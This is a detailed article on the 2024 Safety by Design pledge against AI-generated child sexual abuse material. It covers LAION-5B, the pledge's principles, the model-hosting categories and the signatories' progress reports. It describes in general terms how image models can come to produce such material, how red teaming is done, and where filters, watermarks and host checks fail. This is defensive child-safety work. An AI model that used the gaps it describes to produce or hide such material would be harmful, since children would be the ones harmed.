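# The Thorn and All Tech Is Human Safety by Design Commitments on Generative AI and Child Safety

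## The problem and the drafting of the pledge, 2023 to April 2024

On April 23, 2024, ten companies that build or distribute generative AI publicly promised to make their systems harder to use for the sexual abuse of children. Two American nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, had brought them together. The pledge has three principles, each with three sub-principles, which cover how companies develop, deploy and maintain AI models. Joining was voluntary. An eleventh company, Invoke, signed in July 2024.

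Thorn has built technology to defend children from sexual abuse since 2012. OpenAI began using one of its products, Safer, in 2023 to catch attempts to upload abuse material to OpenAI's image tools. Thorn was therefore a supplier to one of the companies whose promises it later collected. All Tech Is Human is a network of people who work on the social effects of technology. Its representative said at an industry conference that the network had over 10,000 people, according to Thorn's *TrustCon 2024 Panel* (2024). The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped pay for Thorn's work on generative AI, including the pledge.

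Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the white paper behind the pledge, defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. It defines AI-generated CSAM as CSAM made wholly or partly with generative AI, which includes real photographs with generated elements as well as entirely synthetic pictures. The paper also uses a wider term, child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), for sexualizing images and audio, grooming text, sexual extortion text, advertisements and requests for CSAM, and text that promotes sexual interest in children. The wider term brings chatbots into the pledge. Anthropic pointed out when it signed that its models could take in images but not produce them. Such a model cannot generate CSAM under the paper's definition, but it could still write a grooming message.

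In the United States, companies report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The reports contained over 88 million files of CSAM and other material related to child exploitation in 2022, and over 100 million in 2023. Companies find much of this material by hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of a file and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known material. This method finds only material already on the list, so it misses newly generated images. To detect new material, companies need a classifier, a model that estimates whether content belongs to a prohibited class. Classifiers miss some prohibited content and wrongly flag some permitted content.

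### Two routes to a harmful capability

An image model can learn to produce abuse material from abuse images in its training data, but it can also become able to do so without them. Models combine concepts they learned separately, an ability researchers call compositional generalization, so a model trained on adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two. When and how models do this was still an open research question, as Thorn acknowledged in *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a comment to the US standards agency NIST.

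A developer who finds and deletes every abuse image closes only the first route. Closing the second means keeping lawful pictures of children separate from lawful adult content, which takes much more sorting and makes the model somewhat less useful for legitimate purposes.

Until late 2023, researchers had thought that image models could produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) only by combining concepts, according to Fortune (2023). The evidence that changed this view came from *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the abuse of online platforms, examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned web images. Developers had used parts of it to train the popular Stable Diffusion image models. The nonprofit LAION compiled the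 dataset, and Stability AI, which later signed the pledge, funded its development, 404 Media reported.

Thiel used two kinds of hash matching, one for exact copies of a file and one that also recognizes altered copies. He added similarity searches and classifiers to find images that might not be on any hash list. The researchers did not look at the material. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's national tipline, confirmed them where it could.

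The search found many hundreds of instances of known CSAM, and outside parties verified further candidates. Press reports gave two totals. The first was over 3,200 suspected images, and the second was the 1,008 of these, roughly one third, that outside checks confirmed. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) used the confirmed figure the following summer. Thousands more probably remained, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), because Thiel had examined only a subset of the files.

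LAION disputes that inference. It withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, then checked all of it against about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, and against further lists from Thiel. LAION (2024) counted 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008, and thinks most of the others were already dead. It calls 2,236 an upper bound, but that holds only for material those organizations had listed by July 2024. Hash matching cannot count images that nobody has listed, so the real number could be higher, though LAION's check makes the larger extrapolations look weak.

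LAION also complained that it heard of the study from a journalist one day before publication, although by LAION's account Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. However, 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that abuse images were getting into their datasets. LAION had built filters to keep them out, and concluded afterwards that filters alone were not reliable enough.

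A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, went online on August 30, 2024, with about 5.5 billion entries. People who still hold the old dataset can compare the two and delete whatever is missing from the new one. LAION also removed tens of millions of harmless links so that the comparison does not reveal which few were illegal. These changes do not affect models that developers had already trained. The Stanford group had also asked people to delete or clean the training sets they had built from LAION-5B, and asked legitimate platforms to stop offering an older image model for download.

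Thiel's study established that abuse images were in the data, but its count of links doesn't measure how much a thousand images among five billion add to what a model can do. The second route would have been available even if the study had found no such images.

### The harms that the drafters named

The white paper lists the burden on police first. In victim identification, investigators examine abuse images to learn who the child is, so that the child can be found and protected. They already search through enormous quantities of files for children who are in danger now. Photorealistic synthetic images add to that quantity and make it uncertain whether there is a real child to find. This uncertainty is why the white paper addresses provenance, meaning information in or attached to a file that shows where it came from.

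The second harm is to children themselves. Offenders use generative AI to sexualize ordinary photographs of children, sometimes to extort them, and to make new images of children who have survived abuse. Schoolchildren use it to bully one another. In a conversation that Thorn (2024) recorded two days after the announcement, Chelsea Carlson, who led child safety work at OpenAI, addressed the common question of whether synthetic material is preferable to real material. Carlson considered it just as harmful and said it can be worse, because it can show a victim suffering abuse that never took place, long after that child has reached safety.

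The third harm is growing demand, for which the evidence is thinner. The drafters argue that synthetic material desensitizes society and increases the appetite for CSAM, and that research links engaging with such material to hands-on offending. They cite a letter from US state attorneys general and an analysis of how print media covered offenders, neither of which can establish causation. When Thorn (2024) updated its web page on the pledge in July, it instead listed the more modest claim that easy generation lowers the social and technical barriers to sexualizing minors.

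The fourth harm involves text. A model can give an offender advice on committing abuse or hiding it.

In early 2024 the drafters described AI-generated CSAM as a small but growing share of the problem, and they treated this as a reason to act quickly. The internet had spread CSAM far beyond the small postal networks of earlier decades before anyone designed safeguards with children in mind, and the drafters did not want that to happen again.

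### The working group

Thorn and All Tech Is Human started their working group in July 2023. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) names Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's vice president of data science, as the group's leader. Thiel, who wrote the LAION-5B study, was close to the drafting. He had published a report on generative models and CSAM with Portnoff and a Thorn colleague shortly before the group started, and he later reviewed the white paper.

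The group took its central idea, Safety by Design, from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. A company following it tries to anticipate harm while building a product instead of repairing the product afterwards. In an interview with Marketplace, Portnoff credited the Australians and said the group's contribution was to be more specific. When asked, Portnoff agreed it was fair to say that no such standards had existed before for generative AI and child abuse.

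Thorn's comment to NIST is undated, but it cites a paper from the last days of December 2023. When Thorn wrote it, the white paper was "nearing completion" and the organizers were still securing commitments from companies. They described the group's task as agreeing on and endorsing a set of specific measures, but the pledge that companies eventually signed rests on broader principles.

Accounts differ on how hard it was to get agreement. Ella Irwin of Stability AI said in the April conversation that winning support inside the company had not been hard at all. Carlson thought the complication was practical, because technical experts had to work out which measures every company could carry out. Emily Cashman Kirstein, who leads child safety policy at Google and used to work at Thorn, said existing tools such as hash matching and classifiers were an advantage, but told the July panel that approval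 had taken a while. A small group had gone from one product area to the next and then through several leadership forums. Portnoff was the least optimistic. In over a decade of this work, Portnoff had seen companies hold back because the subject was too horrific to look at, or because no solution was perfect. They were all speaking at events Thorn organized to promote the pledge, so their accounts are poor evidence about any disputes in the drafting.

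### Who wrote it and who signed it

The list of authors and the list of signatories overlap less than one might expect.

| Organization | Place in the white paper | Signed the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (through its cloud business, AWS), Civitai, Metaphysic, Stability AI | Author | April 2024 |
| Anthropic | Acknowledged for review | April 2024 |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | None | April 2024 |
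| Invoke | None | July 2024 |
| Hugging Face, Inflection | Author | No |
| Teleperformance | Author | No, but promised to support its clients |

Only four of the eleven signatories are authors, but authorship is an imperfect record of who took part. Cashman Kirstein thanked Google colleagues for taking part in the working groups, and Thorn (2024) named Anthropic in its press release among the companies that had outlined the principles.

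Hugging Face's absence from the signatories is more consequential than that of Inflection, which develops closed models. Hugging Face is a third-party host, meaning it distributes models built by others, and the drafters give it as an example of a company that hosts both open models and datasets. They list it as an author without naming a person, although one of its researchers is among the reviewers. Civitai, another large host of image models, did sign. Neither Thorn nor All Tech Is Human gave a reason in its announcement for Hugging Face's or Inflection's absence.

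Thorn's press release of April 23 named nine companies and left out Amazon without giving a reason. Polgar's announcement for All Tech Is Human included Amazon the same day, as did the statements of OpenAI (2024) and Civitai. Thorn listed Amazon three days later and has done so since. The correct count for April is therefore ten companies.

Polgar expected to add more companies "over the coming weeks". Invoke, whose software lets studios run openly licensed image models, joined in July. No other company had joined by April 2025, a year after the pledge began, not counting Teleperformance, an outsourcing firm that promised to help its clients meet the principles but did not adopt them for itself.

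### What signing involved

Signatories publicly promised to follow the principles and agreed to publish updates on their progress. Some companies also committed to the white paper's more detailed recommended mitigations (Portnoff and Simpson, *Safety by Design*, 2025). The drafters mentioned outside audits only as an option for companies. Theodora Skeadas of All Tech Is Human, who had worked on transparency reports at Twitter, said on the July panel that the weakness of voluntary disclosure is that a company can withdraw it, as Twitter had done.

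Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every company report every three months. According to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024), only three accepted that interval: Civitai, a model host; Metaphysic, a film effects company; and Invoke, a maker of studio software. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI agreed to report once a year. Microsoft's own statement on the day of the pledge was less definite, promising to share progress "regularly" without naming an interval (Microsoft, 2024). The largest developers would not owe their first reports for a year, and until then the public record of the pledge would depend on the three companies reporting quarterly.

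## What the companies promised in April 2024

Thorn lists the same nine sub-principles for every signatory.

| Principle | Sub-principle | Core of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Source training data responsibly | Avoid or mitigate risky data, remove CSAM and CSEM, report confirmed CSAM, and address the risk of having children alongside adult sexual content |
| Develop | Stress-test models | Test throughout development for the ability to produce AI-generated CSAM and CSEM, and use the results in training |
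| Develop | Employ provenance | Develop provenance or detection tools for generated images and videos, with deliberate misuse in mind |
| Deploy | Safeguard products and services | Combat abusive content and let users report it |
| Deploy | Host models responsibly | Assess the company's own models before hosting, and minimize hosting of other developers' models that generate CSAM |
| Deploy | Encourage developer ownership | Endeavor to publish child safety information about models |
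| Maintain | Limit access to harmful tools | Remove models built to produce CSAM, and nudifiers (services that turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude) |
| Maintain | Invest in research | Study new threats and keep safeguards up to date |
| Maintain | Fight abuse material on platforms | Detect, remove and prohibit CSAM and CSEM |

Thorn's white paper adds 23 recommended mitigations, which are specific measures for carrying out the principles. It rates the expected impact of each as "incremental" or "significant" and lists the kinds of company each measure concerns, such as developers, hosts or search engines. It also marks most of the measures as relevant to closed models, open-weight models or both. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which the paper mostly calls "open source", and run it privately. When they do, its developer cannot see what they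 ask for or what the model produces.

### Training data

Safety by Design calls on developers to know which datasets they use and to exclude sources that experts have linked to CSAM. If a developer cannot tell whether a new dataset has been audited, it should scan the files with tools such as hash matching and classifiers and exclude any material they flag before training. It should do the same, where possible, with data it already holds. If the flagged material came from an existing dataset, such as LAION-5B, in which Thiel had found abuse images, the developer should also notify the curators.

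Signatories promised to report confirmed CSAM to the authorities. US federal law already requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to report and preserve such material. Some AI developers may fall into neither category, so the promise may go further than that law requires of them.

A model trained without any abuse images may still produce them by combining what it learned from lawful pictures of children and lawful pornography. Hash lists and CSAM classifiers can't prevent this because neither kind of material is CSAM, so a developer has to identify which files show children and which are sexual, then exclude one of the two groups from the training data.

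The signatories promised to address this risk in training data for image, video and audio models, but they did not promise any particular method. Under the corresponding mitigation, developers of open-weight models should make "best efforts" to keep depictions of children and adult sexual content out of the same training data. Developers should also keep all adult sexual content out of the training data for de-aging models, which make people on screen look younger.

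*Safety by Design* claims only that separation makes misuse harder. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on other data, so the original dataset does not determine what later versions can do. Sorting also depends on automated tools, which may work better for some children than for others. *Safety by Design* gives the example of a tool that is more likely to find CSAM of light-skinned children than of dark-skinned children, and advises companies to test for such differences. It also warns that reviewing abuse material can cause lasting trauma, and recommends that companies support the employees and contractors who do it.

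### Testing, filtering and provenance

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail. The Safety by Design commitments call for companies to do this throughout development, and again whenever an update measurably increases a model's abilities in a risky area. After each round, developers should use the findings in training so that the next version responds better to the same test.

The promise to test applies only "within the bounds of law", because trying to generate abuse material may itself be illegal. Safety by Design advises companies to consult lawyers and suggests two indirect methods. A tester can check separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic pictures of children, and treat strong results on both as a warning. Alternatively, a tester can connect the model directly to a classifier, which returns a score without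 anyone rendering an image. Both methods give weaker evidence than a direct test would. Safety by Design cites only "some evidence" that the separate abilities predict the combined one, and the second method depends on a classifier that works well on generated material.

In its announcement, Microsoft asked for legal frameworks that would support red teaming. Stability AI promised in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to work with law enforcement agencies, where possible, to test models legally and safely.

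When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can also check the model's inputs and outputs. The Safety by Design paper recommends looking for prompts that seek abuse material, CSAM among uploaded files, and abuse material in the model's output. In the April conversation that Thorn published, Cashman Kirstein said that Google compares requests with known hashes and prohibited terms, and refuses to return a result if it finds a red flag. Google then runs classifiers over the response before the user sees it. The paper recommends these checks only for closed models, because a developer cannot run them on an open-weight model on someone else's computer.

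According to the white paper, a company that finds abuse can also suspend the user, or add a rule to the model's filter to block a request that produced abuse material before. Because automated tools make mistakes, the paper recommends a way to appeal and, ideally, human involvement in these decisions.

Signatories promised to let users report problems or give feedback. The suggested method is a real-time reporting option inside the product, with links to support services. When a third party hosts a model, users should be able to report the model itself.

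Prevention messages are warnings that appear when someone seems to be seeking CSAM. The principles mention only "prevention efforts", and the messages themselves are a recommended mitigation. The white paper describes their expected effect as incremental and acknowledges that the methods for triggering them might be imperfect. Its notes on mitigations also say that safeguards should work in every language a product supports, and that companies should not offer services in languages where they cannot protect users. This language rule does not appear in the principles.

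A company can show a picture's provenance by attaching a record to the file, with details such as the prompt and any input images, or by embedding a watermark in the picture, which usually reveals only whether a particular tool made it. People can try to remove either one, so the drafters think combining them will work best. For open-weight models, they recommend building the watermark into the generation process. They also want hotlines and police to have any software they need to read these signals.

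The signatories promised provenance "with adversarial misuse in mind". C2PA is an industry standard for attaching provenance records to files, but people can strip these records out. Portnoff later interpreted the promise as requiring more than adopting C2PA. On this reading, a company must also find out how well the standard resists misuse and, if necessary, support something more robust. A durable mark can show investigators that a picture came from a participating tool, but a picture without one could be a photograph or the output of a tool that adds no mark.

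### Hosting and the safety categories

For their own models, companies promised assessment and mitigation before hosting. Their promise about other developers' models is looser. They would host in a way that "minimizes the hosting of models that generate AIG-CSAM", the documents' abbreviation for AI-generated CSAM, and have clear rules against such models. The white paper has a more exact procedure, which relies on these categories of image and video models:

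- Category 1: the model cannot generate CSAM.
- Category 2a: the model can generate CSAM when a user explicitly asks for it.
- Category 2b: the model can generate CSAM inadvertently, without an explicit request.
- Category 2c: someone has optimized the model specifically to generate CSAM.

A third-party host might receive a new image model. The developer did not build it for abuse, but it can produce abuse material on request. The model would therefore belong in category 2a, although the host would not know this yet.

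The host can compare the file's hash with Thorn's list of known category 2 models. A new model will not be on the list, so the host has to assess it directly. Thorn also offers a test dataset for this purpose. The dataset can help a host confirm that a model is in category 2, but Thorn warns that the dataset cannot assure the host that a model is outside it.

If the assessment puts the model in category 2a, the host should not offer it until someone has reduced the risk. The developer might retrain it on better-sorted data, or edit the trained model to suppress the unwanted ability. If neither is practical, the host can restrict the model to hosted generation, where users run it on the host's servers but cannot download it, and the host can filter their requests. A host that offers only downloads would have to refuse the model. The host should refuse a category 2c model outright.

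All this assumes that the host can test the model. "Safety by Design for Generative AI" describes automated testing at the scale of a large host as a future opportunity. Where a host can't feasibly assess a model directly, the paper recommends that the host require the developer to complete a child safety section in the model card, a short document that describes the model. The suggested questions cover the training data, any mixing of adult and child imagery, filters, provenance, red teaming and what the model can produce. The host uses the answers to decide whether the model meets its policies or has a "high likelihood" of being in category 2a or 2b.

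In the example, an honest developer might disclose that the training data mixed children with adults and that nobody had red-teamed the model. The host could then demand changes. A careless or dishonest developer might get the same model accepted, because the host relies on the developer, who wants it published. The document does not define "high likelihood". It also sets no threshold for how often a model must produce abuse material, or how much effort this must take, before the model counts as category 2a, so read literally, producing it once is enough.

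Safety by Design also recommends that hosts assess models they accepted before any such procedure existed. A host should take down category 2a and 2b models temporarily and restore them after mitigation, or restrict them to hosted generation if mitigation is impractical. It should remove category 2c models altogether. Third-party hosts that cannot test a model can again rely on its model card. These steps do not recover copies that people have already downloaded, so checking a model before release is more valuable than checking it later. Portnoff applied the hosting promise to models that a host offers for download as well as models that it runs itself.

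### From the draft to the final paper

The comment that Thorn sent to NIST before the pledge contains earlier versions of 13 of the 23 mitigations. Several became weaker before publication.

| Measure | Draft sent to NIST | Final white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Separating children from adult sexual content | Closed and open models | Open models only |
| Result of red teaming | The next version can no longer produce the content when given the same query | The next version is less able to produce it |
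| Assessment by third-party hosts | Before hosting any model | Where possible, otherwise through the model card |
| Checks on inputs and outputs of closed models | Developers and hosts | Developers and companies that host their own models |
| Scanning training data | Datasets with no known audit | Also data already held, where possible, with notice to a dataset's curators |

The wording in the last row changed in the other direction. Some of the weaker wording is also more realistic, because developers cannot easily guarantee that a model has lost an ability.

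The most important change concerns separating children from adult sexual content in training data. The draft instructed all developers not to include children in datasets that contain adult sexual content, and to make best efforts to keep the combination out of a model's training data as a whole. The final paper calls only for best efforts on both points, and only for open-weight models. The drafters gave no reason for the change. One possible reason is that a company with a closed model can filter requests and results, while a company that releases its parameters cannot. But a closed model trained on both kinds of content may still be able to combine them, so safety depends on the filters working every time.

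The principle covers both open and closed models, so it applies to more companies than the mitigation does, but it requires less of them. A company with a closed image generator promised to "address the risk" of mixing the two kinds of content, and it could argue that filters are enough.

### How binding the text is

The pledge sets no deadlines, numerical targets or penalties. Jasper (2024), writing for Google in *An update on our child safety efforts and commitments*, called it a "voluntary commitment", and Cashman Kirstein described the principles as a roadmap.

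The signatories promised without qualification to detect and remove CSAM from training data, report what they confirmed, and remove nudifiers and purpose-built abuse models from their platforms and search results. Other promises give companies more discretion. They will "endeavor" to provide information about their models, and will "avoid or mitigate" risky training data. The provenance promise is the most qualified. Companies will deploy solutions "such as considering incorporating watermarking", and only "as technically feasible", so a company could consider watermarking, decide against it and still claim to have kept that part of the promise.

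The mitigations are more specific than the principles, but Portnoff and Simpson note that some companies accepted only the principles. This matters most for hosting, because those companies did not promise to use the four categories.

The paper lists some measures as future opportunities rather than recommendations, as they were not yet practical or were beyond smaller organizations. These include a standard safety assessment for the whole industry and safeguards in the software that people use to run and modify models. One of the programs listed is InvokeAI, whose maker, Invoke, later signed the commitments.

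### The companies' own versions

Microsoft published the full text of the principles, changed only to put it in the company's voice. Meta published almost the same text with two limits. It said it would apply the principles "as appropriate", and it added in a note that the promise about harmful tools "only applies to search engines and public-facing third party model providers". The white paper names Facebook and Instagram as examples of social platforms, but does not name Meta among its examples of search engines or model hosts. The note may therefore exempt most of Meta's business from this promise.

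The white paper only partly supports Meta's reading. Its mitigation on nudifiers addresses only search engines, but the one on known abuse models also covers social platforms. Thorn's page has no exception for Meta.

OpenAI shortened the nine sub-principles to eight brief items. Its list omits responsible hosting and does not mention children alongside adult sexual content. Provenance appears only as a promise to "deploy solutions to address adversarial misuse". OpenAI also replaced the promise to remove harmful models and nudifiers with a promise to remove new AI-generated CSAM from its platform. In the same announcement, OpenAI committed to safety measures "as articulated in the Safety by Design principles", so the list may be only a summary. Thorn's text is therefore the better one to cite when holding OpenAI to the pledge.

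Jasper's post for Google describes the company's own safeguards rather than restating the principles. These safeguards include hash matching and classifiers for training data, which Google said it was still integrating.

Stability AI and Anthropic listed mitigations in addition to the principles. Stability AI adopted all the principles and 20 of the 23 mitigations. Its promise to separate children from adult sexual content covers all its image, video and audio models, whereas the white paper limits this mitigation to open models. It also promised provenance by default in every image and video its models produce, which is firmer than "as technically feasible". The three mitigations it left out were removing known abuse models, reassessing models already hosted, and investing in tools that protect pictures from AI manipulation. The first omission has little effect, because the principles it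 adopted already include removing such models.

Anthropic committed to the principles and listed 17 mitigations it said it was "working towards". It omitted separation, provenance, assessment before access, reassessment of hosted models, and the removal of nudifiers and known abuse models. Most of these omissions are consistent with Anthropic's business, since its models did not produce images and it did not run a search engine. The omission of assessment before access is harder to explain, because Safety by Design recommends it for closed models too and covers text such as grooming messages. Anthropic did promise red teaming and phased release, which partly overlap with that assessment.

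The drafters had rated seven of the 23 mitigations as incremental, including written policies, warnings and model card sections. Both companies accepted all seven. Every measure that either company left out had been rated significant.

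## What the companies reported, from July 2024

Thorn gathered most of the progress reports by surveying the companies about what they had done on each sub-principle and requesting figures on the results. It sometimes followed up with an interview. Every report carries a notice that Thorn "has not independently confirmed, investigated or audited" the company's answers. Thorn (2025) described publishing the reports as part of its plan for accountability, because it lets the public pressure companies that fall behind.

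Thorn also had ties to some of the companies. OpenAI and Stability AI used its detection tools, and Amazon gave it millions of dollars' worth of free cloud services and technical support in 2024.

### The quarterly reports

In the quarterly reports, Thorn compared each company's answers with its promises and rated every sub-principle. The best rating, "no current gaps observed", means the company's own account matched its promise. The first report, for July 2024, included ratings for Civitai and Metaphysic. Invoke received its first ratings in October.

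| Sub-principle | Civitai, July 2024 | Metaphysic, July 2024 | Invoke, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not applicable | No gaps | Not applicable |
| Stress testing | Not applicable | Not started | Not applicable |
| Provenance | Not started | Some progress | Some progress |
| Product safeguards | Some progress | No gaps | Some progress |
| Hosting | Some progress | Some progress | Not applicable |
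| Developer ownership | Not started | No gaps | Not applicable |
| Harmful tools | Some progress | Not applicable | No gaps |
| Research | No gaps | No gaps | No gaps |
| Abuse material on platforms | Some progress | Some progress | Some progress |

Metaphysic did better in large part because of its business. It trained models on footage from film studios, which had to guarantee that the footage was legal and that the people in it had consented. Only Metaphysic's employees could use the models. The company also used classifiers to keep sexual content separate from pictures of children in its training data. It put the accuracy of its sexual content classifiers at around 95% but told Portnoff that its age estimation tools were less accurate. Keeping the material separate depends on both tools, so mistakes about age make the separation less reliable.

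Civitai reported few figures in July 2024. It had sent 72 reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline in the first half of the year, but could not say how many concerned images made on its own servers rather than uploads. It promised several of the missing figures for the next report.

In October, Metaphysic and Civitai both told Portnoff that they had made no additional progress. Metaphysic was raising money and had put its resources elsewhere, and Civitai said other work had taken priority. Metaphysic gave the same answer in January 2025.

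Before the January report, Civitai began scanning the images that models on its servers produced and checking its whole collection daily for models it had already banned. It also extended its ban on nudifiers, which had covered only tools advertised for use on real people. Portnoff raised Civitai's rating for product safeguards to "no current gaps observed", the best rating. No other rating changed in the three quarterly reports. Civitai received this rating even though it put the accuracy of its in-house image classifiers at 75% to 80%.

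Civitai's figures, which count from the day it joined unless marked otherwise, developed as follows.

| Civitai's count | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts flagged | Over 120,000 | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| Warnings shown to users | Over 120,000 | 1,262,555 | 1,691,460 |
| Generated items reported to NCMEC | Over 100 | 178 | 191 |
| Models built for abuse, removed | 5 to 10 a month | 183 | 258 |
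| Uploads of such models blocked | Over 400 | Not supplied | 380 |
| Nudifiers removed | Not supplied | 4 | 19 |

Some of these numbers are hard to compare with each other. Civitai's reported total of blocked uploads fell from over 400 to 380, though a running total cannot fall. This may be because Civitai changed how it tracked them, as it said in January it was doing. The number of warnings rose tenfold in three months partly because Civitai changed when it showed them. In October users saw a warning whenever Civitai blocked a prompt, but by January they saw one before the system had decided whether the prompt broke the rules.

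### The first annual report

Thorn published its first annual report on October 21, 2025, six months after the end of the year it covered. Companies could answer the survey, link to reports they had already published, or both. They could also choose whether Thorn would analyze the gaps between their promises and their actions. Thorn listed these gaps under the heading "Not Yet Implemented".

| Company | Answered the survey | Supplied its own report | Gap analysis |
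|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic | Yes | No | Complete |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Partial |
| Meta, OpenAI | Yes | No | None |
| Anthropic, Google | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | No | Yes | None |

Because the analysis was optional, almost all the gaps that Thorn attributed to a named company were at the smaller signatories. Google and OpenAI may also have had gaps. The annual report also dropped the four ratings, so there is no simple way to track a company from one year to the next.

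The documents that companies supplied vary in usefulness. Stability AI's follows the pledge closely, and in it the company admits several shortcomings. Amazon's covers all of the company's businesses, with a short section on AI. Microsoft's *Addressing AI and child sexual exploitation and abuse risks* places the pledge in a longer history that begins with PhotoDNA, the hash-matching technology Microsoft developed in 2009. Civitai had been trying to get a PhotoDNA license since at least July 2024 and was still trying when the annual report came out. Without the license, Civitai could not compare uploads with NCMEC's list of known CSAM.

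### Training data

All the signatories had promised to detect and remove CSAM from their training data. A year later, according to Portnoff and Simpson, Anthropic was still "actively working to set up" hash matching to do this. It had begun running a general filter for sexual content on images collected from the web. Anthropic released no models that year that could produce images, video or audio, so the delay was less dangerous than at a company that did, but the promise has no exception for models without those abilities. Anthropic did use hash matching on its users' uploads, where it found 859 instances of CSAM and reported them all.

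Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for CSAM and CSEM. Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that this figure refers to a general filter that removes nudity. Such a filter can miss CSAM because it often has low production value and differs from other nude images. The filter can also miss sexualized pictures of clothed children. But removing all nudity helps prevent a model from combining adult sexual content with pictures of children. Mistral AI's partial gap analysis did not cover training data, so Thorn listed no gap beside the figure.

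Stability AI also relied on general filters. It reported that it had compared lists of known CSAM with "a subset" of its current training data and found no matches. That result gives little evidence about the rest of the data.

Meta filtered its datasets except those that people had fully reviewed and those from platforms it believed were already screening for CSAM. To judge a platform, Meta considered the platform's own terms of service and any public claims that it monitored for such material. OpenAI said only that it took steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content.

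Google scanned its data with both hash matching and classifiers. In 2025 it found "a number of instances" of CSAM while preparing datasets, and reported them to NCMEC before training. Amazon also found CSAM in data from the public web. LAION-5B was therefore not the only dataset that contained CSAM.

Metaphysic was the only developer in the survey that described a system for separating children from sexual content. Civitai, which doesn't train models, reported a similar check on the datasets that users upload to customize models. It said it reviewed all of these datasets and found 74 instances of CSAM.

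### Testing and provenance

Google wrote over 19,000 test prompts, covering risks from grooming messages to sexualized images, and evaluated more than 700,000 model responses in 2024. These are the largest testing figures in the annual report, but Google did not say how many responses failed. Anthropic reported that its own child safety specialists led tests of all its models, with contributions from outside experts. Meta said US law restricted its testing.

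Stability AI used an indirect test suggested in the white paper, which treats a model's ability to produce adult sexual content as a warning sign. It reported testing all its models this way and finding no problems. Before Stable Diffusion 3 was released, a British police unit that investigates online child abuse also tried to make it produce CSAM and failed. This is stronger evidence than the company's own tests because the testers came from outside the company, but only Stability AI's account of the police test is public.

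Metaphysic had run two trial red teaming exercises but had not started regular ones. In July 2024 it had said it would start them in early 2025, and the annual report repeats that plan even though the date had passed.

Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic each reported that all their output carried a record of its origin. This was new for Civitai since January. Thorn found that none of the three had assessed whether its method could withstand deliberate misuse. Google required a robust marking method, such as its invisible watermark SynthID, in applications that generate images, video or audio. Amazon put an invisible watermark and a C2PA record in images from its own models. Meta used visible and invisible marks but acknowledged that people might still remove them.

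Stability AI fell short of its promise to include provenance by default. A year after signing, it attached C2PA records to files that customers made through its online service, but its openly released models added no provenance information during generation. The company said other watermarks it had tried reduced image quality. Thorn wrote in its summary of the year that provenance in openly released models was "nearly zero" across the industry.

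### Hosting

Civitai had the most serious gap in hosting, since distributing other people's models is its main business. It did not test new models for their ability to produce CSAM before offering them, and it had not tested those it already hosted. It also had not added a child safety section to its model cards, which the white paper gives as the fallback for hosts that cannot test. It worried that such a section might point offenders to models without safeguards. It relied on automated checks of a model's description and sample images, and on user reports, which had to include evidence against the model.

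Civitai blamed a lack of automated testing tools and hardware. In the July 2024 report, it hoped to have a trial system "later this year". The same phrase appears in the annual report, where it refers to 2025.

Civitai ran models on its own servers with small add-ons that suppress their ability to depict particular concepts. It had not applied these add-ons to all the downloadable models that needed them, including an older family that researchers had confirmed could produce CSAM. Over the year, it took down 282 models after discovering they could produce abuse material, and restored 15 of them with safeguards.

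Invoke does not distribute models, but users can load their own into its software. It blocked any model on Thorn's list of models built for abuse, and said nobody had tried to upload one to its online service. It could not count attempts on the open-source version, which people run themselves. On the online service, Invoke did not scan uploaded images for CSAM or check what users generated.

Mistral AI relied on another company, Black Forest Labs, for image generation, but had not confirmed what safeguards that company used. Black Forest Labs had not signed the pledge. Mistral AI also did not check the output of its own hosted models, and had no measures to stop customers from training its models on abuse material.

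Anthropic reported that it assessed every new model before release, although it had left this mitigation off its list in 2024. Amazon said it scanned for known CSAM on Bedrock, the service through which it offers other developers' models. Its report for 2024 does not mention testing those models before hosting them.

### Why the counts cannot rank the companies

By April 2025 Civitai had flagged 338,292 prompts and reported 191 generated items to NCMEC. Invoke had flagged 3,302 prompts and reported all of them. The two companies were counting different things, so these figures do not show that Civitai ignored most offenders or that Invoke's service produced 17 times as much AI-generated CSAM. For prompts on its servers, Civitai filed a report when a human reviewer confirmed that the resulting image was AI-generated CSAM. Invoke reported attempts, and because it did not check its output, it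 could not know how many had succeeded.

Calculating a rate of abuse requires the total number of prompts. Civitai gave enough information to do this only once, in January 2025, when it said its flagged prompts were 0.027% of all requests, which implies roughly 935 million requests. The annual report leaves out the percentage, and Invoke never gave one.

Neither company measured how much its filters missed. Invoke said it had not found a case in which its system failed to catch an abusive prompt, but it did not check the output, so it had little chance of finding one. Its total rose from 73 to 2,822 between October and January, though some of the increase may come from its switch during those months from an outside monitoring tool to its own.

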